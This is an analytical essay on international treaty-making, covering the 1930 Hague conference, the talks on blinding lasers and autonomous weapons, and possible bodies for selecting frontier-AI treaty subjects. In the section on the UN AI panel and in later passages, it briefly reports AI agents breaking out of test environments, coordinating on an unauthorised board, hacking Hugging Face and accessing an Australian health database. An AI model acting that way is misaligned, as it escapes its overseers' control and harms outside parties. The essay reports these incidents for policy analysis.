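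Poor preparation certainly made the 1930 conference less efficient, but its results were predictable from what governments had already written. In the week the conference opened, The Spectator's *The Hague Codification Conference* (1930) called agreement unlikely on the responsibility of states and doubtful on territorial waters, and was hopeful about part of nationality. The magazine had read the governments' replies, in which Japan, for instance, considered responsibility "not yet ripe for international codification". Three correct forecasts are not many, but they suggest that delegates failed because of disagreements they already knew about. Good preparation does not guarantee agreement either. The General Assembly more recently left the ILC's finished draft on crimes against humanity waiting for five years.

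An **overloaded agenda** can't explain the plastics talks, which have one subject, or the pandemic talks, which have come down to one annex. A long agenda can help. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea finally set a maximum breadth of twelve nautical miles for territorial waters, as part of a package that also gave coastal states fishing rights out to 200 miles. Delegates at The Hague had no power to make such a trade. A large agenda therefore causes trouble mainly when its subjects are unrelated and leave nothing to trade, as with nationality and territorial waters.

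The effect of choosing the wrong forum is harder to judge. Governments discussed forests in four UN settings without reaching a binding agreement, so moving the talks did not help. A forum's rules may matter more than which body hosts the talks. Countries in the plastics talks disagree about whether they may vote if consensus fails. But governments adopted the high seas treaty by consensus, so they can reach agreement without a vote.

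Objections from powerful states could explain many of the failures, including those on competition policy and forests. They matter most when a treaty would be pointless without the objector, as a treaty on tactical nuclear weapons would be without the United States and Russia. But several powerful states supported protecting coral reefs, and that effort still produced no treaty.

**Conflicting interests** fit more of the late failures than any other explanation, from the minimum standard for the treatment of foreigners in 1930 to plastics today. But the high seas negotiators reached agreement despite a conflict much like the one over pandemics. Richer countries have most of the laboratories that can turn the genes of marine organisms into medicines, and poorer countries wanted a share of the benefits.

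One difference is that the high seas negotiators could leave some of this conflict until after the treaty was in force. If members cannot reach consensus on rules for sharing the benefits, they can adopt them by a three-quarters majority, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). The immediate stakes were probably lower too, which would make it easier to accept a treaty with open questions. A medicine from a deep-sea organism may be decades away, whereas a country in an outbreak needs vaccines within months. A selection committee that expects a conflict should therefore ask what governments could trade and what they could safely postpone.

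### Strict obligations and wide participation

A treaty that governments have adopted and ratified may still change very little. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains on Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Their paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), pools the results of the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their makers intended.

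The researchers could include only treaties whose effects somebody had measured, out of more than 250,000 in existence, so this discouraging result does not mean that every other treaty failed. Comparing members with non-members is also difficult. Governments often join treaties they already comply with, which can make a treaty look more effective than it is. If non-members change their behaviour because of a treaty, the comparison will make it look less effective than it is.

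Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to help. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise governments to use it more in fields such as the environment. But a government with doubts about a treaty will be more reluctant to join if the others can punish it for breaking the rules.

An example with invented numbers for plastics shows the trade-off between strict terms and wide membership. If countries with 40% of world production accept a strict treaty and cut their output by 30%, world production falls by 12%, assuming other countries change nothing. If countries with 95% of production join a weak treaty and cut by only 5%, world production falls by just under 5%. The strict treaty therefore cuts production more, despite its smaller membership.

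But factories outside the strict treaty may expand to serve the customers that its members no longer supply. If *p* is the members' share of production, *d* is the size of their cut, and *l* is the share of the cut that outsiders replace, the reduction in world production is *p* × *d* × (1 − *l*). If outsiders replace half of the cut, the strict treaty reduces world production by 6%, slightly more than the weak one does. If they replace more than about 60%, the weak treaty produces the larger reduction.

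How much participation a treaty needs therefore depends on how much outsiders can undermine it. Two countries that protect each other's diplomats get the full benefit whether or not a third joins them, but a catch limit on whales is worth much less if a large whaling nation stays out and takes what the others leave.

Negotiators can compromise in several ways. CNA reported that one idea in the plastics talks was to make some obligations optional. This would probably attract more members, but the main producers could decline the most important obligations. The 1930 protocols on nationality had the same weakness.

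Another way is to start with a general treaty and add stricter rules later. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how the tobacco convention took effect in 2005, and how states then adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012 that took effect in 2018. States could act on the main treaty during those thirteen years. Under the pandemic agreement, by contrast, states must finish the annex before they can sign the main text. This protects poorer countries, which would lose bargaining power if the rest of the agreement took effect first, but it also means that a disagreement over the annex keeps the parts already settled from binding anyone.

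## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: one ban and one unfinished negotiation

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its main text is short, and the restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which. A new protocol binds only the states that accept it, so adopting one is closer to making a new treaty than to adding a chemical to the Stockholm Convention's list.

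The convention's parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, nine years after governments first raised the subject. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

### A ban on one use of lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A similar beam can burn the retina before the victim can blink. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on using lasers to blind people at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of eye doctors, laser specialists and military officers between 1989 and 1991. Sweden kept pressing for a protocol, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch published research on American laser programmes.

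The protocol that governments adopted in Vienna in October 1995 is narrow. It bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether or not they have other combat functions. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The protocol protects the naked eye and eyes with glasses, but not a soldier looking through binoculars. The blindness must be incurable and leave the victim with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes, meaning the victim sees less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200.

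Under the protocol, armies can still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs, destroy optical sensors and dazzle people temporarily. If a tank crew's rangefinder happens to blind an enemy soldier, the crew has not broken the ban, because the rangefinder was designed to measure distance. Parties must take feasible precautions against such accidents. The protocol does not ban developing, producing or stockpiling blinding lasers, and it provides for no inspections.

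The United States resisted a ban on blinding lasers until September 1995, only weeks before governments adopted one. It probably changed its mind because it would lose little. The ban let it keep the lasers it relied on, and blinding weapons did little that bullets could not. They could also become cheap and portable enough for anyone to use against American pilots, and a Chinese company was already marketing one. Public revulsion at deliberate blinding made it politically harder to keep resisting. Few armies had to give anything up, because few had built their plans around the weapon. The protocol is usually described as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle.

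Even so, the United States did not ratify it until 2009.

### From the Human Rights Council to a draft text

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent investigator on unlawful killings, warned about such weapons and called for national moratoria. In an interview with Goldberg, who hosts a podcast on the UN, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced the talks under the weapons convention back to Heyns's report. Moving the issue to the convention made sense because its meetings bring together diplomats and military specialists. But the convention's parties, unlike the Council, cannot decide by majority vote.

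Three years of informal meetings followed, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts, whose members speak for their governments despite the name, began work in 2017. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 5*, Panama argued that year for banning the weapons before they existed, because developing them would create powerful interests opposed to controls. Australia, South Korea and the United States called a prohibition premature. Both sides had a point, since it's hard to write rules for a weapon nobody has built, but governments are less willing to give up a weapon after they have paid for it.

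In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which required a government to give up a weapon. The parties confirmed that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because a machine can't be held accountable. They also agreed that regulation should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

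A review conference in 2021 did not open negotiations either. In 2023 the parties gave the experts the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", as quoted in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Governments could work on rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group's chair kept a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it between sessions.

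The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The United States and Russia had pushed to weaken it, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The final text no longer included references to the design and development of the weapons, or requirements that their behaviour be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It still recognised that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with humanitarian law. It also restricted weapons that nobody could use lawfully, though existing law arguably does that already.

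### Three disputes

In 1995, negotiators could define a blinding laser as one designed to blind people. An autonomous weapon is defined as one that fires without a human decision, which also describes equipment navies have used for decades, such as guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Governments with such equipment demand weak rules if the definition covers it, but a narrower definition could exclude a drone whose operator approves every target it suggests without checking the target first.

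The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed identifying the weapons' characteristics instead of negotiating a definition. In a 2024 submission, the United States still considered a working definition unnecessary because humanitarian law applies to every weapon. But it acknowledged that governments had wanted different outcomes because they had different weapons in mind.

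Governments also disagree about whether existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the way to solve problems with conventional weapons was to comply fully with existing law. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the delegate complained that some countries and campaigners were justifying new bans with humanitarian concerns that were very often invented. Russia wanted decisions by consensus that balanced humanitarian concerns against national defence.

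The United States set out its case in a working paper of 4 November, which Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* summarises from Newsweek. It argued that:

- existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons
- governments can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes
- a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the states that ratified it
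- nobody has established that these weapons are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, and autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians

The last argument is the strongest. Blinding lasers are designed to cause one specific injury, whereas the harm from an autonomous weapon depends on its software, targets and location. A missile-defence gun on a ship in mid-ocean, for example, endangers few civilians. But this variation is a reason to ban some uses and regulate others, which is roughly what many supporters of a treaty want. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest.

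The argument about speed is weaker, because the United States also proposed to spend five years writing the non-binding rules. Its point about separate regimes applies to every treaty, including the blinding laser protocol, which the United States later joined.

The ICRC doubts that existing law is enough because users may be unable to predict or limit the weapons' effects. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If the weapon may search a district for six hours and strike whatever matches a target profile, the commander has to make that judgement without knowing who will be nearby. Existing law requires the judgement but sets no specific limits on the area or length of a search. A treaty could, though armies would no doubt disagree about the numbers.

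The third dispute is about whether new rules should be binding, and it partly follows from the other two. A government that thinks the law is already adequate has little reason to accept new obligations. Self-interest also matters. The countries that most firmly oppose a treaty include some of the largest investors in these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked negotiations.

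### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November with several proposals before them. The table compares the proposals that had a definite timetable with the result.

| Proposal | Period | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding |
| The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland | Two years | Binding |
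| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
| Decision adopted | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | Undecided |

Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiations that would leave the legal form open, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. This may be why news reports disagree about the French and German positions. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists both countries as supporters of binding rules, while a Guardian account relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* says they favoured a non-binding agreement. The Guardian account also lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

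Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed this demand, according to IBTimes UK. Delegates spent much of the week in private, informal talks and never carried out the conference's planned formal review of the convention's existing protocols.

Governments came fairly close to agreeing to negotiate on autonomous weapons. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes a draft, seen by AFP, that proposed talks on a "framework protocol". The protocol would essentially have codified the humanitarian law that applies to these weapons and progressively developed further rules where appropriate. This was a clever compromise, because a government that thought existing law sufficient could see the protocol as writing that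 law down. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

But Russia may not have been the only obstacle. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to Thöni, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for wording everyone could accept. Still, before the conference the United States had opposed a binding mandate, and it never had to say whether it would have blocked one alone.

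After a night of talks, delegates agreed on Saturday morning that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. "Elaborate" allows the experts to draft, so this is more than another discussion, but they had already drafted a set of elements under their previous mandate. The parties again postponed the choice that had divided them, which was whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The experts will make a recommendation on that in 2028.

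Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse, which seems about right.

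The delay matters more than it did in 2017 because the weapons are closer to use. Experts cited by IBTimes UK saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use, but activists say that some armed drones have already struck targets independently. Such claims can be hard to settle because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person approved the strike. Verifying compliance with a treaty would be difficult for the same reason, and a software update could remove the requirement for human approval after an inspection.

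### Leaving the forum

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere without Russia's consent, and there are enough of them to start. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call for negotiations. The Assembly decides by vote, so it can adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked in a consensus forum. It did this in 2013, adopting the arms trade treaty within days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference in March.

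States could also set up an independent process, as they did for antipersonnel mines. In May 1996 the parties to the weapons convention tightened its protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada gathered governments that wanted a ban and challenged them to sign one by the end of 1997. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States failed to win the exceptions it wanted, but it could not block the text because delegates could adopt it by a two-thirds vote. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, and delegates agreed on a ban in May 2008, fifteen months after the first meeting.

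The drawback is that the main military powers can stay out, and China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban. Even so, its parties destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the legal trade largely disappeared. A country that clears its minefields also makes its own farmers safer, whatever other countries do. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the treaty after Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. They said they might need mines to defend themselves against Russia.

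Such a treaty would probably be harder to sustain for autonomous weapons than for mines. Mines are old weapons with substitutes, and most armies could give them up without falling far behind. A drone that can find its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link may have no good substitute, so a country that renounced it could be at a serious disadvantage against a neighbour that had not. A treaty without the main producers would leave most of the weapons unregulated and might lose the members that felt most threatened. It could still stop its members from buying or supplying the worst systems, and give courts and campaigners a standard to cite against countries that had not joined.

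In September, the United States called the weapons convention "the best and most credible forum" because it brings together the relevant expertise and all the key countries. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) also considers the expert group the best forum for discussing military AI. Both governments have a reason to prefer a forum where they hold a veto, but the point about including all the key countries is fair.

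Staying in the convention does not guarantee their participation either, since Russia could join a consensus on a protocol in 2028 and then decline to ratify it. States that want a strict treaty therefore risk less by negotiating elsewhere than the list of absentees suggests, especially if they also stay in the Geneva talks. They could start from the elements that every party, including Russia and the United States, accepted in September 2026, and restore the requirements that those two countries had removed.

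## Who could select frontier AI subjects for a treaty

The League gave its Committee of Experts the job of listing subjects, consulting governments and reporting which subjects were ripe for a conference. No international body has that job for AI. The closest equivalent is the task given to the diplomats who will chair the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. They must consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance", as quoted in CADE Project's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

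A priority area need not be a subject for a treaty, since governments could prioritize training teachers in AI without wanting a treaty on it. The result will also only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. An earlier draft would have required governments to negotiate a declaration on the priority areas, but they dropped this before adopting the final text in August 2025.

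Several bodies could do some of the work of selection:

| Body | Who takes part | What it may do | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Assess research and publish reports | Two members from each; the US government objects to the Panel |
| Global Dialogue | UN members, companies and others | Discuss; its co-chairs write a summary | China supports it; the United States objects |
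| UN Security Council | 15 states | Debate, and bind all UN members | Both have a veto |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange views and make bilateral arrangements | Both |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that join | Consider additions to the convention once it is in force | The United States signed in 2024; China did not negotiate it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join | Coordinate policy and share technology, as China proposed it | China leads it |
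| ILC | 34 lawyers serving as individuals | Choose legal topics and draft texts | Neither government has a seat |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in one resolution, without a vote. During the negotiations, governments limited the resolution to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. This limit excludes autonomous weapons, but it is awkward for frontier AI because the same model can find security flaws for a hospital or an army.

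The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, as WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", but America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel.

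The Panel's main task is to write an annual report on research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so the Panel can explain that a risk crosses borders but has no mandate to recommend a treaty.

It also publishes shorter briefs, including one on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the brief's account of an incident in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a November brief, it stressed the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Panel, said that models perform worse and may be less safe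 in many languages, including African and Caribbean Creole ones, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

A selection committee could use both findings. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that harm can spread well beyond the company that built a system. Marivate's point implies that a model may pass its tests in English and still be unsafe elsewhere, so a treaty that relied only on tests in the developer's own country could leave other countries exposed. But neither finding helps predict whether governments would accept a rule, so someone would have to ask them, as the League did with its questionnaires.

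The Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, attracted more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in AI discussions before. The meeting produced no negotiated text, but its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September.

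Governments' statements in Geneva had little in common. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statements contained very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security, and access to the technology was the subject most likely to produce commitments.

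Access to AI is probably a promising subject, because most governments want it and it fits the UN's work on development. A treaty on the most dangerous systems has weaker prospects, because many governments worry more about being left without AI than about what the best models can do. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

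### Washington, Beijing and the Security Council

The United States and China can make arrangements without waiting for other UN members. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue".

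The channel would be useful if, for example, agents built by an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, because Beijing could not easily tell this from a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

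Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

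Chan's forecast is plausible, but a bilateral dialogue can help select subjects for a wider treaty. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Washington and Beijing keep returning to one subject, such as incident reporting, other governments will have better evidence that the two are willing to negotiate on it than a questionnaire is likely to give them.

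Its weakness is that countries outside the talks can be harmed too. On 23 September the prime minister of Australia, which is not part of the dialogue, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

That same day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Council could set up a committee to choose subjects, or impose duties on every UN member.

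It will probably do neither soon. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The United States and China can each veto a resolution.

### An existing treaty, a Chinese proposal and the ILC

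The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, so it can enter into force without ratification by any country that builds frontier models.

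Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties can consider additions, so that conference could select further subjects. But the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Many of the worst frontier risks are close to those exclusions. China took no part in the negotiations, so it would have to join a treaty that others wrote.

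Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. It could attract developing countries that want access to models and chips, and its members could take up safety as well. But the United States is unlikely to let a body based in China decide which of its companies' activities need a treaty.

The ILC is the only body in the table that regularly chooses subjects for international legal texts. It can take up pressing concerns, so it could consider AI despite the lack of state practice. It would be a good choice for a narrow legal question, such as when a government must answer for harm that a company's model does abroad. But its members are 34 part-time lawyers, who are poorly equipped to decide which capabilities make a model dangerous.

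### Seventy-nine votes to fifty-seven

The most recent UN vote on civilian AI suggests that governments would find it hard to agree on a body to select treaty subjects. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions.

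The draft supports the Panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, reports that it also opposes a few countries and companies monopolising AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026), citing the TASS news agency, reports that China, India and Brazil voted for it.

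The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before any substantive discussion there. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural. Russia's delegate replied that the draft created no duplicate processes and accused Western countries of using pretexts because they disliked sharing technology.

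Both accounts may be partly true, since governments often give procedural reasons for opposing a text whose substance they dislike. The European Union had supported the Panel in February, so its vote against a resolution supporting the Panel was probably an objection to Russia's attempt to shape the next stage.

The majority was also small by treaty-making standards. Excluding abstentions, 58% of the states voted yes. Under the usual two-thirds rule for a diplomatic conference, supporters would have needed 91 votes, 12 more than they had. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. The same states vote there, so a different result would be surprising.

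On 23 November, just before the committee voted, Guterres asked governments at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible independent oversight. He wanted common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models.

This was a proposal for compatible national rules, and the summit did not aim at a treaty. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* calls the hosts' closing declaration a political appeal and notes that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. Guterres listed what the framework should contain but did not say who would choose among the subjects if governments could not agree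 on all of them.

Some governments may prefer to start with a smaller group. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that AI companies should have to accept its principles to sell in a market. That would give countries without frontier developers some influence over countries that have them, if their markets were large enough.

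### Three designs for a selecting body

Governments could ask independent experts to list AI subjects for a treaty, write the list themselves, or let experts propose subjects and then decide which to keep.

Independent experts could start soonest, because the Panel already exists. They understand the technology better than most diplomats, and they could list a subject that a powerful government would prefer to keep off the agenda. But they would have to guess what governments would accept, as the League's experts did. The companies that build frontier systems also hold much of the evidence about them, and a committee with no power to demand that evidence would depend on what the companies chose to publish.

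Giving company researchers seats would bring in some of that knowledge, but also conflicts of interest. The Panel already had a similar dispute in February, when Ukraine abstained from the vote, saying the Russian member had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the Panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing such rules would be a sensible condition for any selection committee.

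Government delegates know what their own ministries will accept, and a subject they choose starts with some official support. Their choice would depend heavily on the voting rule. If they voted by majority, the 79 states that supported the Russian draft could put access to technology at the top of the list, and the United States could ignore it. If they needed consensus, one government could keep the list empty for years, as the talks on autonomous weapons have shown.

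Many governments also lack the specialists to judge the subjects for themselves. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. A delegate without specialist advice may vote with their regional group.

If experts proposed subjects and governments then screened them, the process would resemble the selection of chemicals under the Stockholm Convention. Experts could publish a short case for each subject, with a draft rule and a way to check compliance. To drop a subject, governments would then have to reject a public argument, which is more embarrassing than never putting the subject on the agenda.

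This arrangement is slow. If the experts took six months, governments took another six to reply and a revision took three, parts of the list would be 15 months old before anyone called a conference. One group of chemicals waited ten years, which would be far too long for AI models that developers replace within months. The comparison with chemicals also makes the AI process look better than it would be, because no AI treaty yet obliges governments to restrict what they list. Governments can also choose poorly when they screen subjects. In 1927 they removed piracy and diplomatic privileges, and kept two subjects on which the conference then failed to reach agreement.

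Even so, this is probably the best of the designs for AI, because the technical and political questions are both too hard to settle by guessing. Governments could reduce the delay by setting deadlines and treating a missing reply as no objection to further study, though never as consent to a treaty. They should also have to say whether they object to the subject, the draft rule or the forum. The Second Committee vote did not separate these objections, so nobody can tell how many of the 57 would oppose, for example, a duty to report incidents.

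For each subject in the screen, the experts could name the states without which an agreement would achieve little, and consult them first. A rule on testing frontier models needs the few countries where companies train them, while a rule on warning the victims of an incident could be useful among almost any group of countries. Smaller countries would have good reason to resent this approach. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Small states should be able to propose subjects and comment on drafts, but giving them an equal vote on the list would not get the United States or China to sign a treaty.

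Governments could try a modest version without creating a new body. The Panel already writes briefs, and the co-chairs of the next Dialogue already have to consult governments on priority areas. Before May 2027 the co-chairs could ask the Panel for a brief on each of a few possible subjects, send the briefs to governments and publish the replies. The American government might well refuse to answer. The co-chairs would then have to infer its position from what it was willing to discuss with China.

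## Which frontier AI risks would pass the tests

Any body screening AI subjects for a treaty would need criteria, and earlier committees used several. The League's experts looked for subjects that met a shared need and faced no grave political obstacles. The governments that cut the experts' list in 1927 also considered how urgent each subject was and how broad the interest in it was. The ILC asks that a subject be concrete and feasible, and that state practice on it be developed. Lawyers and diplomats devised these tests for subjects like consuls and territorial waters, and two of the tests can mislead when applied to AI.

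### The older criteria applied to AI

Governments have acknowledged a shared need, at least in general terms. At Bletchley Park in 2023, China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line at the start. Agreeing on what to do about these risks is harder, and many of these governments care more about access to AI.

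Urgency is easy to argue for, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and Australia later disclosed that one of them had accessed a government health database. But this criterion helps little in choosing among AI subjects, because supporters of almost any subject can say it is urgent.

Breadth of interest is harder to judge. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main international work on AI governance. Some of the others may lack staff rather than interest, since nearly 170 states went to the UN's meeting in Geneva in July. Some subjects also don't need broad interest. A rule about AI in nuclear command could work even if only the nine countries with nuclear weapons accepted it.

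A duty to warn another government within a day of learning that a model has broken into that country's hospitals is a concrete subject. "Frontier AI" as a whole is too general to be one, as "nationality" was in 1930. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that proposals for AI arms control often concentrate on specific, well-defined capabilities because broad bans are difficult and software is hard to verify.

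State practice exists, but it is recent and uneven. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law passed the same year requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A South Korean law that took effect in January 2026 also places safety duties on such developers. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, though that rule is not specific to AI.

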